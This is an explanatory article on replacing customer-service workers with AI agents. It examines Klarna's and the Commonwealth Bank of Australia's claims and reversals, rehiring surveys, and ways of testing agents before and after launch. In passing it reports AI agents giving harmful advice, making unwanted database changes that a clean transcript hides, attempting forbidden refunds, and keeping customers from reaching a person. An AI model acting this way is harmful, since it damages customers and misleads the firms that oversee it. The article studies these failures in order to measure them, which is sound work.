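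The limits have to cover totals as well as single transactions, because an AI agent that wrongly pays $30 to one customer may pay it to thousands. A daily cap on refunds, with an alarm when the software reaches it, would catch a repeated error in hours. Meta could have set a similar alarm for password links sent to addresses that were new to Instagram. Spending limits don't prevent harmful advice, though, which caused all the damage in Tessa's case.

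## Firms that brought people back

The invented firm needed only 40 of its 100 support workers according to its first scorecard, but 76 after the corrections for hard cases and returning customers. If it had already cut to 40 before making those corrections, it would have to hire 36 people, and a newspaper could fairly report that it had replaced its staff with AI and then changed its mind. But the AI agent would still be doing the work of 24 people.

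If each dismissal costs $8,000 and each new worker costs $6,000 to recruit and train, the 36 unnecessary dismissals would cost the firm $504,000, or six months of its corrected saving of $84,000 a month. A firm that stopped replacing workers who leave would avoid most of this cost. At the 31% yearly turnover of British contact centres, a team of 100 would shrink to 76 in about nine months.

A reversal here means that a firm restored human work it had cut, or had decided to cut, because of AI. Most articles about reversals mention Klarna, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Ford and IBM. Only Klarna and the bank were cutting customer service, and the four companies differ widely in how much they cut and how much they restored.

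### Klarna's first scorecard

Klarna is a Swedish payments company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. In February 2024, a month after launching an AI agent built with OpenAI, it published the results listed in OpenAI's *Klarna*.

| Klarna's claim | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of customer service chats | How many customers had their problem solved |
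| The work of 700 full-time support workers | How Klarna converted chats into workers |
| Customer satisfaction on a par with people | Whether similar customers gave the two sets of ratings |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | How soon a customer had to return to be counted, and through which channels |
| Under 2 minutes to resolve a request, against 11 before | How much of the gap came from easier cases |
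| $40 million more profit in 2024 | What Klarna would have spent otherwise |

Klarna's measures were better than most because they included repeat inquiries. In later interviews, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained some of the other figures.

Klarna got its support workers through outside suppliers. Siemiatkowski said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company usually needed about 3,000 of them and now needed a little over 2,000. The 700 jobs were 23% of the 3,000, although the AI agent had taken two thirds of the chats. Part of the difference may come from phone calls and emails, which aren't counted as chats, and some of the rest probably comes from AI agents usually getting the easy cases.

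At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would keep about 3,160 people busy for a month if each spent 8,000 minutes on contacts. That is far more than the 700 Klarna claimed, and more than all the workers its suppliers provided. But customers spent much of the 11 minutes waiting. In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast interview *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, Siemiatkowski put the human average at about 14 minutes and said the AI agent was faster because support workers ran several chats at once. Customers gained from the faster replies, but Klarna couldn't count all those minutes as staff time saved.

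The satisfaction result is harder to accept. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that about 30% of customers didn't use the AI agent, most commonly because they typed "Agent" straight away to ask for a person. He thought many of them had had bad experiences with older chatbots. Klarna was comparing customers who were willing to talk to software with a group that included those who refused, and the second group probably also had harder problems. We can't infer from the equal ratings how the same customers would have rated each service.

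Klarna once came close to a fairer test because of a bug. In a few thousand conversations, customers didn't know they were talking to software, so they couldn't rate it lower for being AI. Siemiatkowski said Klarna read the transcripts and concluded that the AI agent was doing very well. He didn't mention comparing those customers' ratings or how often they came back.

He told CBS News that the key measure for errors was whether the AI agent made fewer mistakes than people on average, and that Klarna also made sure the AI's mistakes were less severe. A low average can still include rare, expensive errors. But a firm with 2.3 million conversations a month could measure even those, since an error that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would occur 230 times a month.

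The $40 million was how much less Klarna expected to spend on suppliers in 2024 than it had budgeted. This figure avoids a fault in the standard savings formula because it uses what suppliers charge instead of an average cost per contact. It works out at about $57,000 for each of the 700 jobs, or $1.45 a conversation if the first month's volume had lasted all year. That is much less than the $5 a conversation that the invented firm first expected to save.

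The $40 million estimate depends on the accuracy of Klarna's budget. If Klarna had planned for more contacts than customers would have made without the AI agent, the estimate wrongly counted the difference as savings from the agent. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that product fixes had also reduced contacts in the past, and that Klarna had improved the manuals its support workers used. Both would lower the suppliers' bill. He didn't say whether the estimate accounted for the cost of building and running the AI agent.

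### What Klarna changed in 2025

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes the interview and calls the change an apparent turnaround.

It isn't clear how much Siemiatkowski blamed the AI agent for lower quality. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the Bloomberg article, explains that investors had cut Klarna's valuation from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion in 2022. Klarna then outsourced more of its operations, turned to AI, and stopped hiring for over a year. Cheap outsourced support could also have lowered quality. Siemiatkowski proposed investing in human support, which fits that explanation at least as well as it fits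 blaming the AI agent.

Siemiatkowski gave no figure for the drop in quality. In its report on the first quarter of 2025, Klarna claimed that satisfaction had not fallen after the launch, according to the trade publication CX Dive (2025). Either quality fell in ways that Klarna's published measures didn't capture, or Siemiatkowski was exaggerating. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an AI agent that couldn't handle complicated questions. The technology writer Gergely Orosz, whom Ivanova quotes, tested the agent in 2024. He called it a filter in front of customer support because it recited Klarna's documents accurately and soon passed him on to a person.

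Klarna began with a pilot of two freelance support workers, who could choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably an hour. The company told CX Dive that it wanted to recruit students, professionals and entrepreneurs. Siemiatkowski said one goal was to replace the thousands of workers at outside suppliers, so the plan was mainly to swap one group of people for another. The AI agent continued to handle two thirds of inquiries.

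Siemiatkowski also promised that customers could always reach a person, an option he had told CBS News in 2024 was important to keep. In June 2025 he predicted that human service would become "a VIP thing" for which customers might pay extra, according to Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future*. Charging for human help would break much of that promise.

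Klarna denies that it reversed course. Siemiatkowski told the newsletter Big Technology that the headlines were wrong and that the company was speeding up its use of AI, while hiring people for higher-end conversations that it used to outsource. heise online reports in *After AI offensive* that he didn't consider the new support workers a major change and still expected Klarna to shrink from 3,000 employees to 2,500 by the end of the year. The trade publication CX Today agrees in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

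Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna employed no support workers, which contradicts the common story that it laid off its own and then rehired them. It had reduced its staff by around 800 people in 2022, before the AI agent existed, and none of them worked in customer service. The 700 jobs were at suppliers, which could move workers to other clients. A large reversal would have meant buying more hours from suppliers, and Klarna hasn't claimed to be doing that. Its statements about human service changed much more than its staffing did.

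### Klarna's later claims and its accounts

On its November 2025 earnings call, Klarna (2025) raised its estimate of the AI agent's work from the equivalent of 700 jobs to 853, and its estimate of the saving to $60 million. Siemiatkowski didn't say whether the $60 million was a yearly figure or the total since the launch. If it was yearly, the saving was about $70,000 per job, well above the $57,000 implied in 2024. If it was the total over roughly 21 months, the saving was about $34 million a year, less than Klarna had expected for 2024.

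Klarna's estimate of how many jobs its AI agent's work equals is just as hard to reproduce. In early 2024 Klarna said the agent's 2.3 million conversations a month equaled the work of 700 people, or about 3,300 each. About a year after the launch, Siemiatkowski told Big Technology that the agent handled 1.3 million "errands" a month, which he equated with 800 people, or about 1,600 each. An errand may be a stricter unit than a conversation, and the agent had also learned harder tasks, such as telling customers why Klarna had turned them down. Both are reasonable explanations for the drop, but another firm can't plan its staffing from a conversion rate that halves in a year.

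Other figures matched those from the first month. In May 2025 Klarna told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82% since the launch, the same as the original fall from 11 minutes to 2, and that repeat issues were down 25%. Performance may have held steady, or Klarna may have been repeating old numbers.

Klarna's accounts offer an independent check of sorts because they include a line for customer service and operations, though this covers more than support. The company published its third-quarter figures in November 2025 (Klarna, 2025), and its half-year financial statements update the comparison (Klarna, 2026).

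| Period | Customer service and operations | Revenue | Cost per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | $44 million | About $705 million | $6.20 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $53 million | $903 million | $5.90 |
| First half of 2025 | $102 million | $1,524 million | $6.70 |
| First half of 2026 | $112 million | $2,054 million | $5.50 |

(CX Dive gave the third-quarter costs as $50 million and $42 million, which differ slightly from Klarna's own table.)

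Klarna's customer service costs rose 10% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose 35%. The slower growth in costs is weak evidence for Klarna's case, because revenue can grow without a matching rise in support requests. People contact support about things they have bought, and a customer who pays Klarna more in interest doesn't necessarily have more questions.

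Klarna's record on cost per consumer is mixed. In the third quarter of 2025, costs rose 20% while active consumers rose 32%, so the cost per consumer fell by about 9%. In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported costs of $58 million, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier, while active consumers rose only 8%. The cost per consumer therefore rose by about 5%. Exchange rates could account for some of this rise, because Klarna reports in dollars and does much of its business in Europe. The better-paid human support that Siemiatkowski promised could also account for some of it. Purchases through Klarna rose 18% in the same quarter, so the cost per dollar of purchases still fell slightly.

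None of this confirms or refutes the $60 million, because the accounts don't show what Klarna would have spent without the AI agent. Every period in the table falls after the agent's launch, so the table shows that the bill has risen since then, but not whether it dropped at launch. It gives a finance director no reason to expect to halve a support budget, as the invented firm's did.

Klarna's headcount doesn't show what happened to its support workers either, because it counts only employees and those workers were at suppliers. Klarna (2026) reported in February that its headcount had fallen 49% since 2022 while revenue rose 104%, and says the fall came from not replacing people who left. Revenue grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026). Klarna had warned that an accounting change would lower its reported revenue from July, so service costs may now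 look higher as a share of revenue even if support hasn't changed.

Klarna may also be measuring more than it publishes. Siemiatkowski said on the 2025 call that each week the company interviewed over 200 consumers and inspected 5,000 interactions in detail. These seem to cover the whole product, not only support. If even a fifth of the 5,000 were support chats, Klarna would be reading about 4,000 a month, eight times as many as a firm that checks 500.

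### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs because it had introduced a voice bot, an AI agent that answers phone calls. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, the bank claimed that the bot had reduced call volumes, and press reports at the time put the reduction at 2,000 calls a week.

If the figure of 2,000 calls a week is right, it is far too low to justify cutting 45 jobs. Handling that many calls at eight minutes each would take about nine people. Each call would have to take about 40 minutes to keep 45 people busy. The bank may have had other reasons for thinking the team was too large, but it hasn't published its calculation.

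The union called the bank's claim "an outright lie". It said calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. It took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank wouldn't disclose its call volumes.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose support workers used to answer 50,000 calls a week. If the bot then handles 2,000 a week on its own while calls to the bank rise by 3,000, staff answer 1,000 more than before. Whether the bank can cut staff depends on both numbers, but a report on the bot's performance contains only the number of calls it handled.

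In August the bank withdrew the cuts. A spokesperson told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The bank apologised and said it should have been more thorough. The union says managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last several months.

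If so, the mistake was in the forecast. A planner who schedules staff a week or two ahead can correct a bad forecast the following week, but a firm that abolishes a job needs to know how many calls will come in next year. A few months of data from a new voice bot aren't enough to predict that.

The bank let the 45 workers stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. This is the clearest reversal of the four because the bank restored the same jobs it had cut and admitted an error. It was also small, affecting less than 2% of the bank's contact-centre staff, which Information Age puts at 2,400.

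Some later reports went beyond the evidence. In July 2026 Quartz reported that the voice bot had failed to cope with the workload and caused a surge in calls. The bank's statement doesn't attribute the increase to the bot, and the union said that calls were rising but didn't show that the bot was the cause. A bot can increase calls if the people it fails to help ring back, but a new fee or a wave of scams can also increase them. The bank could tell these causes apart by checking how many callers had spoken to the bot in the previous week.

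Union pressure and the bank's faulty assessment both contributed to the reversal. The case was due back at the commission on August 25, and under Australian law a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. A bank without a union might have kept the cuts and paid for the overtime. But the union had a strong case only because staff could see the queues.

### Ford and IBM

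Quartz reports that Ford spent three years hiring 350 veteran engineers to deal with quality problems that automated systems had missed. Charles Poon, a vice president of engineering, said Ford had wrongly assumed that it could feed its design requirements to AI and get a good product without experienced people overseeing the work. The engineers have since overhauled the AI tools, and the chief executive, Jim Farley, credits the effort with saving hundreds of millions of dollars on warranties and recalls.

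It is unclear how many of the 350 engineers had previously left Ford. Quartz calls them "returning" engineers, but *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, an Associated Press article (Bussewitz, 2026), says that Ford "hired or promoted" them, and any who were promoted already worked there. Neither article describes Ford dismissing 350 engineers because of AI, so the case is better described as a correction than as a reversal. Ford still uses the AI tools and told the Associated Press that they had contributed to its gains in quality.

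The Ford case is still useful because the mistake took so long to show. A faulty part can pass an automated inspection and cost money a year later, when customers bring their cars back. Ford's warranty bills were a delayed sign of the mistake, as repeat contacts and lost customers are for a support team.

IBM is a weaker example. Quartz reports that the company's AI system for human resources handled about 94% of requests and couldn't resolve the other 6%, some of which needed ethical judgment. It also mentions IBM's plan to triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, but the two facts may be largely unrelated. IBM plans to hire across all its business units, and its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, explained the plan by saying that a company that hires no junior staff now will have no experienced staff in three to five years.

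The 94% is a share of requests, and the unresolved 6% may be a larger share of the work. If each unresolved request took ten times as long as the others, they would make up 39% of the work.

Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) says IBM cut 8,000 workers in 2023 and rehired some because its software lacked empathy. The number may come from an interview that year with IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who said the company would pause hiring for back-office jobs and that AI could replace about 7,800 of them over five years. Leaving jobs unfilled over five years is different from dismissing 8,000 people. IBM may have rehired some human resources staff, but its new entry-level jobs are different from the old ones.

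### What the surveys count

Four well-known cases can't show how often firms reverse. Surveys come closer, but they ask different people about different things.

In Gartner's surveys of customer service leaders, 20% said in 2025 that they had cut staff because of AI, and 21% said so in 2026. Each survey covered a few hundred people, so the one-point difference could easily be chance. About four in five service organisations have made no such cuts, so they have none to reverse.

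Robert Half, a recruitment firm, surveyed hiring managers in the United States and Canada. According to Information Age, just under a third of those who had cut a role primarily because of AI later rehired for the same or a similar one. The most common reasons were that AI needed more human oversight and quality control than expected, and that the business still needed people for their relationships and knowledge of the company.

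Quartz reports the same finding as nearly one in three hiring managers having cut a role and brought someone back, a much larger group than one in three of those who had cut a role. If only a fifth of managers had cut a role, the smaller group would be about 7% of all managers, rather than 33%.

In a survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39% of business leaders had cut jobs as part of an AI rollout, according to Quartz, which cites a CNBC report. Of those, 55%, or 21% of all the leaders surveyed, later said it had been a mistake. A leader who regrets the cuts may think the firm chose the wrong jobs or moved too early, and still not want anyone back.

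In 2025, Visier, which sells software for analysing staff data, found from employment records that about 5% of laid-off workers had returned to their former employer. The figure covers layoffs for every reason, so it doesn't measure how AI has performed.

| | Whom the figure covers | Finding | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Customer service leaders | 20% had cut staff because of AI in 2025, 21% in 2026 | Research and advice |
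| Robert Half | Hiring managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI | Just under a third rehired for the same or a similar role | Recruitment |
| Orgvue | Business leaders who had cut jobs in an AI rollout | 55% called it a mistake | Workforce planning software |
| Visier | Laid-off workers, whatever the reason | About 5% returned to the same employer | Staff data software |

The figures of a third and 5% can both be true. Suppose 30 firms each lay off 20 people, and ten of the firms later bring back three each. A third of the firms have rehired, but only 30 of the 600 workers, or 5%, have their jobs back. Firms can also fill a restored job with somebody new, perhaps in a country with lower wages, and Visier's figure would not count that hire.

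Robert Half earns money when firms hire, and Orgvue when they plan their cuts more carefully, so each company has an interest in its result. Their numbers may still be accurate, but a recruiter has little reason to publicise a survey showing that firms are happy without the people they let go. The managers Robert Half surveyed worked in fields such as finance, law, marketing and healthcare, according to the Associated Press, so its figure may not apply to call centres.

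Ivanova's article on Klarna also cites a survey of 2,000 chief executives by IBM, which sells help with AI projects. Only one in four of the AI projects in the survey had delivered the expected return. This is evidence of disappointment with AI projects, many of which never involved cutting jobs.

Articles often cite forecasts alongside these findings as if they were the same kind of evidence. Gartner has predicted that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire for similar work by 2027. Forrester has predicted that firms will quietly refill half of the jobs they cut because of AI, often abroad or at lower pay. Both may turn out to be right, but they are opinions rather than observations, so they don't show that reversals are common. If Gartner's own survey is a guide, its forecast would mean that about one service organisation in ten rehires.

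### Other reasons for cutting and rehiring

Rehiring is evidence about AI only if AI was the real reason for the cut. In May 2026, AI was the most common reason American employers gave for layoffs, for the third month in a row. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such cuts that month, about 40% of the total announced, Quartz reports. But the stated reason may not be the real one. A chief executive may credit new technology rather than admit that sales are weak or the company hired too many people, a practice known as AI-washing. Firms also cut jobs to free up money for AI, whether or not they believe it can do the work.

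A firm that blames AI for job cuts it would have made anyway may rehire when business picks up, which will look like a failure of AI. Klarna's hiring freeze followed an 85% fall in its valuation, and it resumed hiring while its revenue was growing and it was preparing to go public. Leggett wondered how many of Klarna's claims about savings were meant to impress investors before the share sale. That is speculation, but Klarna had a reason to make its savings sound large in 2024.

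Firms also rehire when they grow. Suppose an AI agent replaces a quarter of a firm's support work, and its support contacts then rise by a third. The firm now needs as many support staff as it had at the start. This would look like a reversal in a headline, but the firm would need a third more support staff without the AI agent.

Press coverage probably overstates how often firms bring people back in some ways and understates it in others. A firm that does so is news, especially if it had boasted about replacing them. But Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, told the Associated Press that firms often reverse quietly, since shareholders may have liked the cuts. Bussewitz concludes that it's hard to know how common reversals are.

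### Firms that have not reversed

Many firms have kept cutting staff. Salesforce's support staff fell from about 9,000 to about 5,000. The British broadcaster Sky said in 2025 that it would cut about 2,000 call-centre jobs as customers moved from the phone to digital services, which include websites and apps as well as AI. Neither company appears to have announced a reversal. In October 2026 the Associated Press named Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger among the latest companies to announce job cuts related to AI.

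If a firm hasn't reversed its cuts, that is some evidence that they worked, and the evidence gets stronger with time. A firm with half the support staff it needs would struggle to hide its queues for two years. But a firm can tolerate slightly worse service for much longer, particularly if the customers it fails leave without complaining.

Firms also differ in how easily they can bring staff back. The Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks, while the workers were still available. A company that closed its call centre two years ago would have to find a building, managers and trainers, so it may accept poor results that the bank would have corrected. Klarna contracted out its support, so it could buy more hours without announcing it. The number of public reversals therefore depends on how firms employ people as well as on how well AI works.

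### Whether the old cases apply to newer AI agents

Klarna launched its AI agent in early 2024, and the Commonwealth Bank made its job cuts in mid-2025. Language models have improved greatly since then, so complaints that these systems couldn't handle complicated questions are poor evidence about what a firm could buy in December 2026. Klarna's agent got better at explaining its decisions within about a year. Siemiatkowski compared the 2024 version to an employee who forgets everything about the company every night. He said it could only be as good as its written instructions, and that this might change.

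Mistakes in measurement don't go out of date in the same way. According to the union, the Commonwealth Bank expected fewer calls than it got. A better voice bot would have finished more of those calls, but it wouldn't have helped the bank predict how many people would phone in the next six months. Klarna admitted putting too much weight on cost when judging the service, a mistake managers can repeat with any model.

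Surveys also lag behind the technology, because a firm has to buy the software, cut the jobs, notice a problem and then recruit before it can report a reversal. The reversals that Robert Half had found by July 2026 probably began with cuts in 2024 or 2025, so they are evidence about what managers expected from the AI of that time. Any reversals of cuts made because of today's AI agents will appear in the surveys of 2027 and 2028.

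Better AI agents will not necessarily make reversals rarer. A firm reverses its cuts when the software does less than managers expected, and their expectations are rising too. In 2024 a firm might have cut a tenth of its staff when an AI agent could replace only a twentieth. In 2026 it might cut half when a much better agent can replace a third, which would leave it short by a sixth of its staff instead of a twentieth. In IBM's survey, 64% of chief executives said that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value.

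## How to test whether replacement works

The invented firm's finance director still lacks several of the numbers needed to tell whether the AI agent saves money, such as how many customers gave up and how many extra severe errors the agent makes. A firm can estimate most of these before it cuts any staff. To do so, it has to test the AI agent before launch, then compare it with people on real customers for months.

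### Rehearsing before launch

In a rehearsal, the AI agent works in a copy of the firm's systems while a second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program checks the records, for example to see whether the right order received the right refund. *τ-bench* (2024), the best-known test of this kind, simulates customers of an airline and an online shop. It introduced a measure of consistency, the share of tasks that an agent completes on all of several attempts.

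Consistency matters because a language model can handle the same request differently each time. If an AI agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

*0.9^8 ≈ 43%*

In practice, failures cluster on certain tasks. Suppose two AI agents both succeed on 90% of attempts. One fails at random on 10% of attempts at each task. The other always fails on 10% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, so it completes 90% of tasks eight times in a row. A firm would much prefer the second agent, because it could give staff the tasks that agent fails.

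In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had language models attempt 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each.

| Model | Success on a single attempt | Tasks completed all 20 times | Tasks never completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
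| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half of the tasks 20 times in a row. If its failures had been spread evenly across tasks, it would have done so for almost none. GPT-6 Astra did worse than the older GPT-5.4 on single attempts but completed far more tasks without ever failing, so it would suit a firm that can restrict the AI agent to work it handles reliably. An agent that completes a task 20 times in a row could still have a failure rate of up to 15% on that task, by the rule of three, so the firm should test many versions of each type of contact.

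The program has to check the records because a failure may not show in the transcript. Across 12 models, 81% of failed attempts ended cleanly after the AI agent had changed the database. In 43% of failures, the agent had made an unwanted change.

### What public scores can tell a firm

The best AI agents now pass more than 80% of tasks in the older τ-bench settings, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026). Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, built a harder test around an imaginary bank with 698 help documents. An average task requires information from about 19 of them and nine or ten actions in the bank's systems. In March 2026 the best model passed 25.5% of these tasks on a single try and 9.3% four times in a row. Some months later the best results on those two measures were 37.4% and 20.6%. At the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score on Artificial Analysis'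 *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, 51.3%, though differences in set-up may account for part of that rise.

These scores are a poor guide to how well an agent will handle a question about a late parcel, which needs one document and one lookup. Scores also depend on the channel. In *τ-Voice*, a test by simulated phone call, voice agents completed 31 to 51% of tasks in clean audio, while GPT-5 completed 85% by text. The tests can also contain errors. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answer keys.

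A firm therefore needs its own test. It could take 200 contacts from last year's records, remove personal details, ask experienced staff to agree on the correct result for each, and run each one through the AI 20 times. At the invented firm's price of $1 a conversation, the 4,000 runs would cost $4,000.

The firm should also decide what counts as passing before it sees any results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents in finance, recommends setting a minimum result for each measure and advises against combining the measures into one score, in which politeness could offset forbidden refunds. The paper also recommends counting the forbidden actions that an agent attempts but the software blocks, because they would otherwise not appear in the results.

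### Simulated customers are too easy

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 real people, who played the same parts in the same 165 tasks. The AI agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated customers were unreliable substitutes for people on τ-bench.

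Simulated customers tend to be polite and give all their details at once. In the study, which included 31 simulators, about 29% of real people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Real people also complained more when the AI agent got something wrong. Li and colleagues instructed their simulated customers to stay patient and never change their goal, so the success rates they reported are probably also too high for real service.

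The people and the automatic grader often disagreed. People rated a third of the conversations the grader passed as failures or only partial successes, and 71% of those it failed as successes. The people weren't always right, since a customer can't see whether the database is correct. A firm should check both the records and the customer's view.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare AI agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. At a firm, employees from other departments could play the customers, preferably after hearing a few recordings of real complaints.

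### A randomised holdout group

After launch, the firm should keep a holdout group of randomly chosen customers whom human staff still serve. It should assign customers rather than individual contacts, so that someone who returns on another channel stays in the same group. Alibaba randomly assigned workers in its Taobao trial, as Wang and colleagues describe. That design measures the effect on a chat well, but a returning customer could get a worker from the other group.

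The firm then compares everyone it assigned to each group, whoever finally served them:

*effect = average for all customers assigned to the AI agent − average for all customers assigned to people*

Suppose 60% of customers have simple questions and 40% have hard ones. When human staff serve them, 10% of customers with simple questions and 40% of those with hard ones contact the firm again. When an AI agent handles the simple questions and hands the hard ones to staff, those rates rise to 15% and 45%.

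| | Simple | Hard | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to people | 10% | 40% | 22% |
| Assigned to the AI agent | 15% | 45% | 27% |

The AI agent raised repeat contacts by five percentage points, but a manager who compared only the contacts it finished (15%) with the whole holdout group (22%) would conclude that it had reduced them by seven. The full comparison also includes customers who refuse to talk to software, as about 30% did at Klarna.

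*Selling in the Wild* (2026) tests AI sales agents on 100 websites and shows some visitors the site without an agent. Its main outcome is revenue per visitor, minus refunds and cancellations over the following month. This includes visitors who never sent a message, because a seller that counted only those who chatted would credit the agent with customers who were already keen to buy.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI customer support agent that answers questions about a company's referral bonuses. For eight days, the company randomly assigned its customers to this agent or an older bot, with about 17,500 conversations in each group.

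| | Older bot | New AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers returning within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Staff time per customer | | 30.4% lower |

The share of conversations that reached staff fell by almost half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but staff time fell by less than a third. The remaining conversations must have taken roughly a third more time on average, as one would expect if the easier ones no longer reached staff. The company had also decided in advance that critical errors must stay below 5% of the conversations that experts reviewed, and the experts found critical errors in 0.7% of a sample of 722.

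The test compared the AI agent with a bot, so it doesn't show how the agent compares with the staff it might replace. It lasted just over a week, and the agent could look up information but not change anything. A 5% limit would also be far too loose for the invented firm, where it would allow 3,000 critical errors a month.

The size of the holdout group determines what it can detect. A common rule gives the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of finding:

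*smallest difference ≈ 2.8 × √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))*

Here *p* is the usual rate and *n₁* and *n₂* are the group sizes. If the invented firm holds back 10,000 of its 100,000 customers and 22% usually return, it can detect a change of about 1.2 points with one month's customers. It can't detect a change in severe errors, because at a rate of one in 10,000 the holdout group would have only one a month.

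The firm should also give holdout customers the usual mix of staff and the waiting times that customers had before the launch. If it cuts staff during the test, those customers will wait longer and give worse ratings, which will make the AI agent look better by comparison. If it gives them its best workers, the agent will look worse.

### Following customers for months

A firm should follow each customer in both groups for the same length of time after the first contact. If it stops measuring after a week, it will miss the most expensive consequences.

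| Outcome | How long to follow each customer | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contacts, on any channel | 7 and 30 days | A return by phone after a chat counts |
| Refunds and compensation | 3 months | A fall can mean fewer mistakes or more abandoned claims |
| Departures and lower spending | 3 to 12 months, past at least one renewal date | A higher rate in the AI group is a cost of the AI agent |
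| Complaints to ombudsmen and regulators, and payments disputed through a bank | 12 months | Too rare to compare monthly, so staff should trace each one to its first contact |

The test needs to detect small differences in departures, because the 420 extra departures that would cancel the invented firm's $84,000 saving are only 0.42% of its customers. If 2% normally leave within three months, the firm can use the holdout group to detect a difference of 0.41 percentage points with one month's customers, which is only just enough. With three months' customers, it could detect a difference of about 0.24 points.

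### Calling back the customers who went quiet

Repeat contacts, ratings and complaints all depend on the customer doing something. To learn about customers who do nothing, the firm has to call them. The invented firm's vendor counts 60,000 contacts as resolved. In 54,000 of these the customer doesn't come back, but in 9,000 of those cases the customer had given up, and the firm doesn't know that until it asks.

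The firm could call 400 of the 54,000 at random a week or two later, so that any promised refund has had time to arrive. The caller would ask whether the problem is fixed, what the customer did instead and whether they expect to buy again, and check the answers against the records. If everyone answers, about 67 will say they gave up, which would put the estimate for the whole group between about 7,000 and 11,000. At five minutes a call, the survey would cost $1,500. The firm should make the same calls in the holdout group, because people also give up on support workers.

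Many people won't pick up the phone, and those who don't may differ from those who do. Trying each person several times, at different times of day, will help more than calling a larger sample.

The firm should separately audit conversations in which customers asked for a person and didn't get one. It can search every transcript for these requests, then read a random sample of the remaining transcripts to see how many the search missed. If 5,000 customers ask in a month and 4,200 reach somebody, the success rate is 84%, and the firm should read the other 800 customers' conversations first. Staff can also pose as customers and count how many times they have to ask for a person.

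### Reviewing risky contacts more heavily

The invented firm's 500 random reviews a month have about a 5% chance of including one of its six severe errors. Suppose 3,000 of the AI agent's 60,000 contacts involve a refund, an account change or a distressed customer, and five of the six severe errors are among them. If the firm reviews 400 of these contacts and 100 of the rest, its chance of catching at least one severe error rises to about 51%.

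The sample is then no longer typical, so the firm has to reweight the results. Each group's errors count in proportion to its size:

*estimated errors = errors found × contacts in the group ÷ contacts reviewed*

Suppose reviewers are counting wrong answers of any kind, most of them minor.

| | Contacts | Reviewed | Wrong answers found | Each review stands for | Estimated wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
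| Risky | 3,000 | 400 | 24 | 7.5 contacts | 180 |
| Other | 57,000 | 100 | 2 | 570 contacts | 1,140 |
| Total | 60,000 | 500 | 26 | | 1,320, or 2.2% |

Without reweighting, 26 errors in 500 reviews would suggest a rate of 5.2%, more than twice the estimate. But with reweighting, one more error among the 100 ordinary contacts would add 570 to the estimated total, so this split is good for catching serious errors but gives an unreliable overall rate. A firm that wants to catch serious errors and measure the overall rate well has to pay for more reviews.

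Reviewers must choose contacts at random within each group. The firm should also sort contacts by its own records, such as whether money moved, because an AI agent that misunderstood a request will probably have mislabelled it too.

### The invented firm's month, recalculated

The firm can now put every correction into one table. The old bill, with people answering everything, was $600,000 a month.

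| | Original scorecard | 0.6 extra severe errors a month | 6 extra severe errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fee | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Support workers, contacts left to them | $240,000 | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Support workers, customers who came back | $0 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
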